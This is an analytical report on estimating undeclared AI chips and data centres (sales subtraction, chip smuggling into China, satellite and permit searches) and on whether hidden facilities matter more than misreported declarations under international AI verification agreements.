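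The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) announces a consultation on minimum performance standards, open until 14 December 2026, and a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Operators whose sites would fail a minimum standard would have more to lose by reporting truthfully than operators who risk only a poor grade.

### Requirements in the United States

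US federal energy surveys of data centres differ from a register that operators must join because the government decides whom to ask, so it knows who has not replied. But a site missing from the mailing list never receives the questions, as with the USDA's farm census.

New York's new register covers companies instead of sites. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened registration for large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even a complete list of these developers would not show how many AI data centres exist, because a developer could register correctly while using data centres that no register lists, and a company that only rents out computing power to developers would not have to register as a developer.

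## Estimating AI chips and facilities that nobody has declared

No worldwide register covers AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Estimating how much AI computing power is out of public view therefore requires combining sales figures, court cases, satellite images and other records, which provide different kinds of information.

| Method | Quantity | Place | Owner |
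|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting located chips from sales | Yes | No | Partly, from company accounts |
| Estimating smuggled chips | Yes, very roughly | Usually only the country | Only in cases that come to light |
| Satellite images and permits | An estimate for each site | Yes | Usually, but often not the user |
| Procurement and trade records | Only a small part | Sometimes | Often the buyer |

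A chip that analysts can't find may be undeclared in violation of a reporting requirement, lawfully private, or untracked because nobody has yet compiled the public information about it.

### Chips sold minus chips found

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

**Unlocated chips = chips sold − chips retired − chips at known sites**

AI chips vary widely in speed, so a simple count would be misleading. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 chip counts as one, and a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3.

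Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from company accounts, analysts' reports and the news. For Nvidia, it starts with revenue from computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales figures. It then splits the revenue between chip models and divides each part by an estimated price to get the number of chips. If the estimated price is 10% too low, the estimated number of chips will be about 11% too high.

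*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, of which Epoch AI had located 5.2 million. That leaves 15.0 million (74%) unlocated. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the total because it expects them to make little difference to such a fast-growing stock. The table shows how an error in each term would change the remainder.

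| What changes | Unlocated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 million |
| Sales were 20% lower than estimated | 11.0 million |
| Sales were 20% higher than estimated | 19.0 million |
| Designers that Epoch AI doesn't track sold another 1 million | 16.0 million |
| Owners have retired 5% of the chips | 14.0 million |
| 2 million are in storage, awaiting installation | 13.0 million |
| Known sites hold 1.4 times as much as estimated | 12.9 million |
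| The estimate for known sites is 1.4 times too high | 16.5 million |

These errors are illustrative but realistic. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales extend to within a factor of about 1.5 of the estimate, though errors for different chips should partly cancel out in the total. The sales figures cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and count chips on delivery, which may be months before they are switched on. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates for known sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors for different sites should also partly cancel out, unless they have a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about which chips a company uses. The remainder would be about 6 million if all the errors that lower it occurred together, and about 22 million if all the errors that raise it did.

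In the *Methodology* for its data centre database, Epoch AI estimates that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing power by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That leaves 54% unlocated, with an interval of 21% to 70%.

Finding more sites shrinks the remainder without making it much more precise. If Epoch AI had located 18.2 million of the 20.2 million chips in March, 2.0 million would have been left, and a 10% error in sales would have been as large as that remainder. This method couldn't reveal a hidden stock of a few hundred thousand chips even if nearly every site had been found.

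The terms in the subtraction also depend on each other. Epoch AI has little direct evidence of how many Trainium chips Amazon has made, so it uses the large data centres that contain them to set a minimum. Trainium chips at an unknown site could therefore be missing from both the sales total and the located total, in which case the subtraction would not show them. The EPA's greenhouse gas inventory has the same weakness where it relies on plants' own reports.

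### Mostly untracked

The growth in Epoch AI's coverage of data centers suggests that much of the uncounted computing power was never hidden. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Coverage was 26% in March 2026 and 44% in September, when the database had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It rose because Epoch AI researched more sites and companies opened some enormous ones that are easy to see, not because owners started declaring their chips.

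Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, which explains part of the remainder. Its database of over 500 AI chip clusters includes older clusters but covers only 10–20% of such clusters' combined performance worldwide, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Coverage also varies by country. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries using Epoch AI's data and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. The two databases can't support a capture–recapture estimate, because Epoch AI used the cluster database to find sites for the data-centre database.

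Far fewer chips are missing when they are counted by owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, starts from the same total of 20.2 million and traces 15.7 million to an owning company. It estimates that much of the other 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving about a million, which it uses as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

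The limit is weaker than it looks because a 5% error in the sales total would also amount to a million, so the true figure could be twice as high. A known owner could also keep some of its chips at an unknown site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes dividing total sales among the main buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. This method doesn't track individual chips, so a company that has secretly resold its chips would still appear as their owner.

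Customs data can show which country chips went to. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. But if a smuggler mislabels a shipment or gives a false destination, the customs record will be wrong.

### Chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An exporter who ships them without seeking a licence resembles a nonfiler, while one who names a false end user has misreported. Most known cases involve a company in a third country that buys the chips and sends them to China.

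Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They gave a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For the paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they modelled two routes and drew a random value for each input thousands of times to get a range of possible totals.

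| | Small resellers | Cloud companies acting as fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2024 | 38–150 | 1–10 |
| Chips per year | About 200–12,000 sold by each | 10,000–100,000 bought by each |
| Share diverted to China | All | 40–99% |

The researchers gave a 75% chance that only resellers were smuggling on a large scale and a 20% chance that both routes were in use. They reserved the other 5% for the possibility that the whole framework was wrong.

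The number of resellers has reasonable support. Journalists had found about 70 and spoken to 25, and the researchers' own search of Chinese websites found a similar number. Sales per reseller are much less certain. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, but some single orders exceeded 2,000, so the researchers used 200 as the bottom of their range. If 70 resellers sold 200 chips each, the total would be only 14,000. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 resellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how many chips large resellers sell.

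Online listings offer a rough check on the estimate of 140,000 chips. The researchers found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. The similarity between the two totals is only mild support for the estimate, because some listings were probably fake and large buyers are more likely to negotiate privately.

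Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated the total from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

For the export side, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. The detection rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

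| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, and the full $2.5 billion is 141,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted. The charges are unproven. According to the indictment, the defendants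 also had thousands of non-working replicas put on display for inspectors, so counting servers at a known site can overstate the number of chips there.

In the other case, according to news reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The same subtraction is more precise here because both figures are counts. The missing 50,000 chips could be in storage or at other sites, though, so Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

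To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end of the trade, Epoch AI adapted Grunewald and Fist's reseller model and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that journalists could detect. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, which produced a narrower range than either set alone. The narrower range is justified if the errors in the two sets are independent, but the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the range may be too narrow.

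The newsletter ChinaTalk has also published an estimate. The table shows the central estimates from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
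| Epoch AI, 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates roughly agree but are not independent. ChinaTalk used Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 as its starting point, and Epoch AI borrowed their reseller model. Epoch AI's totals are higher in H100-equivalents mainly because it assumes that smugglers handled more of the newest chips.

Prosecutors have since brought further cases, including one in autumn 2026 against a Californian business owner accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The estimates already allow for undetected smuggling, so a new case does not automatically raise them.

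Smuggling explains only a small part of the computing capacity that Epoch AI had not located in March. The central estimate of 660,000 is about 4% of those 15.0 million H100-equivalents, and even 1.6 million would be 11%. The estimates exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent, a practice US rules generally allow. Smuggled chips are in China in breach of US export law, but reselling them there is legal, and whether their users have failed to declare them depends on what China requires.

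Serial numbers would let officials match individual chips instead of subtracting totals, much as title numbers would help match the UK's land and ownership registers. Grunewald and Fist propose requiring anyone who moves or transfers more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months to report the chips' serial numbers, new owner and new location to the US government. Smugglers could still file nothing or lie, but officials could trace a chip found in the wrong place to its last declared owner.

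### Searching for sites

Physical searches usually start with a tip. After news reports that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there by comparing them with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. A search for one site can also reveal others, as when Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta site in Ohio.

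To estimate how much computing power a site holds, Epoch AI usually works from its cooling equipment:

1. Count the cooling units and fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove.
2. Convert this into the power that the computing equipment can use.
3. Infer which chips are inside from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the power by the amount each chip needs.

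The cooling estimate can be very accurate. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied. But the estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Electrical power is also an imperfect guide to computing power. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses less electrical power (824 MW) but has more computing power (1,019,000 H100-equivalents) because its chips do more per watt. A wrong guess about the chips could therefore change an estimate by more than half, even if the MW figure were exactly right.

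Air-quality permits provide separate evidence, because data centres normally need one for their diesel generators. The application may give the owner, the address and the number of planned buildings. However, generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to the power of the largest sites, because some have far less backup than they would need at full load. Plans also change after companies file them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

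Epoch AI has found 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Most are in the US, but the method also works elsewhere. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Finding a site doesn't always reveal who uses it, because AI developers often rent computing power under secret contracts.

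Epoch AI expects its search to miss several kinds of site:

- **Sites that nobody has mentioned.** Without a news story, a rumour or an entry in another database, Epoch AI may have no reason to look in the right place.
- **Sites below about 100 MW.** These are harder to find, though together they could hold a lot of computing power. At the ratios for New Carlisle and Abilene, a single 100 MW site could hold 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 with 100,000.
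- **Sites without online permits.** Local governments differ in what they publish, and many countries publish less than the US does.
- **Sites without obvious outdoor cooling.** Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, but each can house tens of thousands of chips.

Most of these gaps need not involve any violation. An owner who has the right local permits but never announces the facility may have no further duty to report. Where a rule like the EU's applies, an investigator can judge fairly well from a site's power whether it is above the threshold, but can't tell from satellite images whether the owner has filed.

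Procurement and trade records, by contrast, often identify buyers but capture very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is under 3% of what US prosecutors allege one group diverted in a few weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The records are useful for choosing whom to investigate but are too incomplete to give a total.

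### Sites that someone is hiding

Facilities are harder to find if their owners are trying to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Electricity data can also help the search, because large data centres use a lot of power whether or not anyone has announced them, but high power use alone doesn't show what a building contains. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that energy monitoring could expose unauthorised data centres, but that smaller violations may require more precise methods.

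*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers adding random inspections to find undeclared AI chips in the US. It assumes an agreement under which all data centres and cryptocurrency mines are already declared, so the inspections would cover other sites. Spreading chips over many sites makes each group less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If 130 small groups were hidden among 235,000 possible sites, the study estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one group with 95% probability. Reaching that probability takes about 5,400 inspections in total, so the annual figure presumably assumes a search of about two years. The estimate also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of possible sites and can recognise the chips. Finding one group would prove that someone had broken the agreement, but it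 would not reveal how many others existed.

Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips be tracked, rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record the chips at the factory and then monitor where they go. Developers can also train one model across several data centres, so finding the largest buildings may not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels. Builders also need many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of the companies that supply them.

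Tracking chips from the factory would not locate those already sold, so inspectors would still need owners' declarations and physical searches to find them. These older chips' share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly if sales kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that rate, chips sold before tracking began would make up about a quarter of the total after 18 months, assuming nobody retired any.

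## Whether undeclared AI facilities matter more than inaccurate declarations

Inspectors have less time to check declared AI sites when they also search for undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* treats the search as the decisive task, because inspectors who can't find hidden computing capacity will monitor only what owners choose to declare.

An *undeclared facility* is a site that its owner should have declared and did not, so it is a form of nonfiling. An *undeclared use* is activity at a declared site that the declaration leaves out. That is misreporting, and so is understating the number of chips at the site. The argument that undeclared facilities matter more has four premises:

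1. A declaration gives inspectors an address, so they can check it for errors.
2. The size and power supply of a known site limit how much it can hide, whereas an undeclared site has no such limit.
3. Those with the most to hide are the least likely to declare.
4. One large cluster of chips can break some AI rules, so one missing site can outweigh many small errors.

### Correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards

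The argument has a precedent in nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked correctness by measuring declared material at declared sites.

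Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, including a plant at Tarmiya that Iraq had never declared. Inspectors could still account for the enriched reactor fuel Iraq had declared, so years of checking it had revealed nothing about the programme.

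In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. In its annual conclusions, the IAEA can say that all nuclear material in a country stayed in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there. For other countries, it concludes at most that declared material did.

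Iraq is good evidence that undeclared facilities can matter more than errors in a declaration, but Iraq also used declared sites for undeclared work. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. Iraq also secretly produced a few grams of plutonium with the help of a reactor that they inspected.

Checking a declared site can also reveal that a declaration leaves out activity elsewhere. In 1992, samples from North Korea's declared nuclear complex suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors asked to see two undeclared waste sites, and North Korea refused. Inspectors of AI facilities would have less evidence to examine, since a computation leaves no chemical residue.

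### Undeclared clusters and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adapts an IAEA framework to AI. It assumes that owners must declare both their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- Owners did the work that they declared, in the way they described.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
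- Known clusters do no large-scale work that their owners leave out.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster, whether at a separate site or inside a known data centre.

In this framework, the last two both concern completeness. "Completeness matters more than correctness" is therefore a broader claim than "hidden sites matter more than false declarations", because it also covers hidden work at known sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* instead counts the use of known chips as a matter of correctness.

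Baker and colleagues do not rank the four tasks. A violator needs to get past inspectors only once and will choose the easiest way, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding a hidden site but only a 20% chance of noticing hidden work at a declared one, a violator who could do either would hide the work at a declared site. Raising the chance of finding hidden sites to 90% would make no difference to that violator, but raising the chance of noticing hidden work at declared sites to 50% would more than double the risk of being caught.

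Whether the risk of being caught deters a violator depends on the stakes. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a rational violator goes ahead if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, that limit is 50%, and only the hidden work is worth the risk. If the gain is three times the penalty, the limit rises to 75%, and the hidden site is worth the risk too.

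The weakest-part rule has two exceptions. A violator may prefer a riskier method if the safer one is too expensive. A violator could also combine a small hidden site with a little hidden work at declared sites, keeping each below the level that inspectors look for. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this combination, for example by halving the threshold for each task.

### What an address is worth

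Knowing where a site is makes errors in its declaration much easier to find, even when each error is too small to detect alone. Suppose a country has 20 declared sites with 500 MW of computing equipment each, and every owner declares 475 MW. If inspectors can measure a site only with a standard error of 5%, they can't tell whether any one owner has understated. But the average of 20 independent measurements has a standard error of about 1.1%, so a 5% understatement across all the sites would be obvious. Averaging wouldn't help if every measurement shared the same error, such as a wrong figure for the power that cooling uses. Visiting these sites also wouldn't measure a 300 MW site that nobody had declared, however many visits inspectors made.

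Knowing a facility's address helps less in checking what its chips do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Satellites and intelligence services can reveal roughly how much a country has invested in chips and power, but not reliably what it computes. Inspectors today could therefore probably detect an undeclared building more easily than an undeclared training run.

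Inspectors also need permission to look around once they arrive. At Tuwaitha they visited the right site but saw only part of it. The IAEA now checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by inspecting them during construction, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

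### How much a site can hide

The second premise is sound if the declaration concerns capacity. A site with a 500 MW power connection can't secretly run 1,000 MW of chips without another source of electricity, and inspectors can look for generators and extra cables. But if the declaration concerns use, the owner could misuse up to the full 500 MW, which is more than the missing 300 MW site could hold.

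Inspectors could look for undeclared use by metering the servers and comparing the chip-hours used with the chip-hours the declared work should have taken. They would estimate the second figure by dividing the declared number of operations by the number an efficient chip performs in an hour. Any excess chip-hours would need an explanation.

It is hard to know what counts as efficient use of the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose inspectors assume 40% for a type of training, but the owner has reached 50%. Declared work that seems to fill a 500 MW site would need only 80% of it, leaving 100 MW for undeclared work. If inspectors assumed 50% instead, an honest owner who reached only 40% would be unable to explain a fifth of the site's chip-hours.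 Inspectors could reduce the risk of both errors by helping honest owners become more efficient, or by checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

A violator may find it easier to misuse a declared site than to build a hidden one, because a declared site already has chips, electricity, staff and an innocent explanation for its heat. A hidden site has to get all of these without attracting attention.

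Large undeclared sites would also be hard to hide. In the satellite-image test that *How to Catch a GPU* relies on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, and the four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This is only one test, and it did not account for attempts to hide the buildings, but a 300 MW site is 30 times larger than that 10 MW threshold. Hiding the site behind another user's electricity meter would be hard too. If a cluster has to stay below a fifth of its host's consumption to avoid notice, a 300 MW cluster would need a host that draws 1,500 MW. Only around 50 industrial sites in the US draw even 150 MW.

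Grid operators can find much smaller loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing perhaps 20–40 kW. BC Hydro, the province's power company, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, but a government hiding its own data centre could falsify grid records or generate the electricity separately. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* adds that a violator could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. A government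 might therefore manage to hide 300 MW from other countries, at least for a while, although a company would struggle to hide that much from its own government.

### Who stays undeclared

Evidence from other registries does little to support the third premise. The TRI nonfilers that Brehm and Hamilton studied in Minnesota were mostly small, and the IRS loses far more money to underreporting than to nonfiling. If AI registries follow the same pattern, most missing sites will be small, and their owners may not know they have to declare them.

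Any company building a 300 MW AI data centre will have lawyers, so a site of that size is unlikely to be missing because its owner didn't know about the register. The owner has probably chosen not to register or has a legal argument for not doing so. A register could therefore be missing many small sites whose owners didn't know they had to declare them, and one large site whose owner evaded the requirement.

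Not all deliberate evaders have reason to avoid declaring. A company or government that already runs declared data centres can hide its work in them. A group with no declared site has to rent computing power under false pretences or build in secret. The premise that evaders will avoid declaring is therefore more convincing for newcomers than for the companies that own most of the world's AI chips. An evader can also use both declared and secret sites, as Iraq did when it declared its nuclear reactors and hid its enrichment plants.

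An informant could expose either a secret site or secret work at a declared site. Baker and colleagues found that the papers on three prominent AI models named between 287 and 1,254 contributors, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret site would add builders, electricians and suppliers to the possible informants. Secret work at a declared site could require fewer people to know about it, since technicians can maintain servers without knowing what the servers are computing. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may have to know in either case.

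### One large site against many small errors

In the example, the 20 declared sites have a total of 10,000 MW, but their declarations add up to only 9,500 MW. One undeclared site has another 300 MW. The register is therefore missing 800 MW, 500 MW from misreporting and 300 MW from nonfiling.

Suppose a treaty caps the country at 9,900 MW. The declared total complies. Correcting the 20 declarations would raise it to 10,000 MW and expose the violation, but finding the missing site would raise it only to 9,800 MW. With a cap of 9,700 MW, either would be enough. Every hidden megawatt counts equally toward a cap on the national total, so misreporting does more damage here because it hides more megawatts.

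A rule against unmonitored clusters above 200 MW gives the opposite result. Each declared site has only 25 MW of unreported capacity, so only the missing site breaks the rule. Correcting all 20 declarations would leave that violation undetected.

Other rules might limit training runs instead of clusters. A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, so 25 MW could power roughly 19,000 of them and 300 MW about 230,000. The times in the table assume that each chip runs continuously at about 790 trillion operations a second, the rate used in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

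| Rule | 25 MW hidden at each of 20 declared sites | 300 MW at one undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| National cap of 9,900 MW | Correcting the declarations exposes a violation | Finding the site is not enough |
| No unmonitored cluster above 200 MW | No violation | Violation |
| No unmonitored training run above 10²⁷ operations | One site needs just over two years | Needs about nine weeks |
| No unmonitored training run above 10²⁶ operations | One site needs about 11 weeks | Needs about six days |

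The fourth premise is clearly right about the 200 MW rule. For a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the missing site is still much more dangerous than a small understatement, since a model trained on the understated capacity would take two years and may be out of date when it is finished. For a limit of 10²⁶, a 5% understatement at a single declared site is enough to break the rule within a few months. The missing site could break it more often, but inspectors could no longer safely ignore small understatements.

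### Clusters spread across sites

The comparison assumes that each site works alone. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of a model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. If the 20 declared sites were linked this way, the 25 MW hidden at each would form a 500 MW cluster. Unless the links reduced efficiency, the cluster could reach 10²⁷ operations in five to six weeks, sooner than the missing site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* finds that the loss of efficiency is usually small unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections.

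The 200 MW rule must therefore define "cluster". The linked sites comply if a cluster means chips in one place, but if it means chips that work together, they have broken the rule through misreporting alone. The same question arose with the three adjoining halls that each stayed below a chemical threshold, but linked data centres can be in different countries.

Undeclared sites can also be linked to train one model. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would leave clusters smaller than about 16 H100s unregistered. An evader could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years with about 1,300 such clusters. The draft also limits each cluster's memory, and an evader who kept to that limit would need almost 34,000 clusters. Each cluster has to hold a full copy of the model, so the limit forces the evader to use a smaller model,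 which takes more training to reach the same performance. Each cluster would be exempt if it worked alone, but the draft counts chips that are networked to run work together as one cluster. The violation would therefore be linking the clusters without registering them, and a visitor to any one building might not notice the links.

With this many sites, "one missing facility" no longer describes the problem well. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that distributed training will work with little loss, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones.

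### How small a dangerous site can be

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Under the assumptions in the table above, the 25 MW hidden at one declared site could train such a model in under three months.

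But 25 MW wouldn't be enough without Anthropic's methods, which probably took many other experiments to develop. The disclosure also uses the word "most", and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. In the post itself, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN argues that the figure is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such plan assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them.

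The next table shows how much hardware a two-year training run would need. Four of the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴.

| Size of training run | H100s needed | Power for computing | Share of a 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 20,000 | 26 MW | 5% |
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 2.6 MW | 0.5% |
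| 10²⁵ | 200 | 0.26 MW | 0.05% |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 0.026 MW | 0.005% |

Smaller hidden sites, towards the bottom of the table, are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. There are also more places to search, from perhaps 335–1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW to 10,000–30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting other buildings with similar electricity use.

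Smaller runs are also harder to find through random inspections. The estimate of fewer than 3,000 inspections a year to find one of 130 hidden groups of chips in the US assumed a run of 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only a tenth as many groups, so *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

Hidden work at declared sites also becomes harder to detect. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over two years would use about half a percent of a 500 MW site's power, which is within the error of some electricity meters used for billing. The uncertainty about how efficiently the chips were working is far larger than that.

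Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as the limits fall, the search for hidden sites would fail before the monitoring of declared ones. Inspectors at a declared site can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power, but they can do neither at a site they haven't found. This conclusion assumes that inspectors have continuous access to the chips, supported by cameras, sensors and secure hardware. Baker and colleagues report that the security features in AI chips are probably not yet robust enough, and that external sensors can miss a small share of a site's work. Without better equipment, inspectors could start to miss small undeclared uses of declared sites at about the same stage as they start to miss small undeclared sites.

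If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt, a task that needs 300 MW today would need about 10 MW in a little over two years. Those rates are estimates of recent progress and could change. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms. He also said that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

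How much undeclared facilities matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. If it has to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, inspectors will need to find smaller and smaller sites, until they no longer can. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent such a capability from spreading. They would use inspections to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences. The largest sites would then remain the most important. Because these are hard to hide, inspectors would have more reason to worry about what declared sites are doing.

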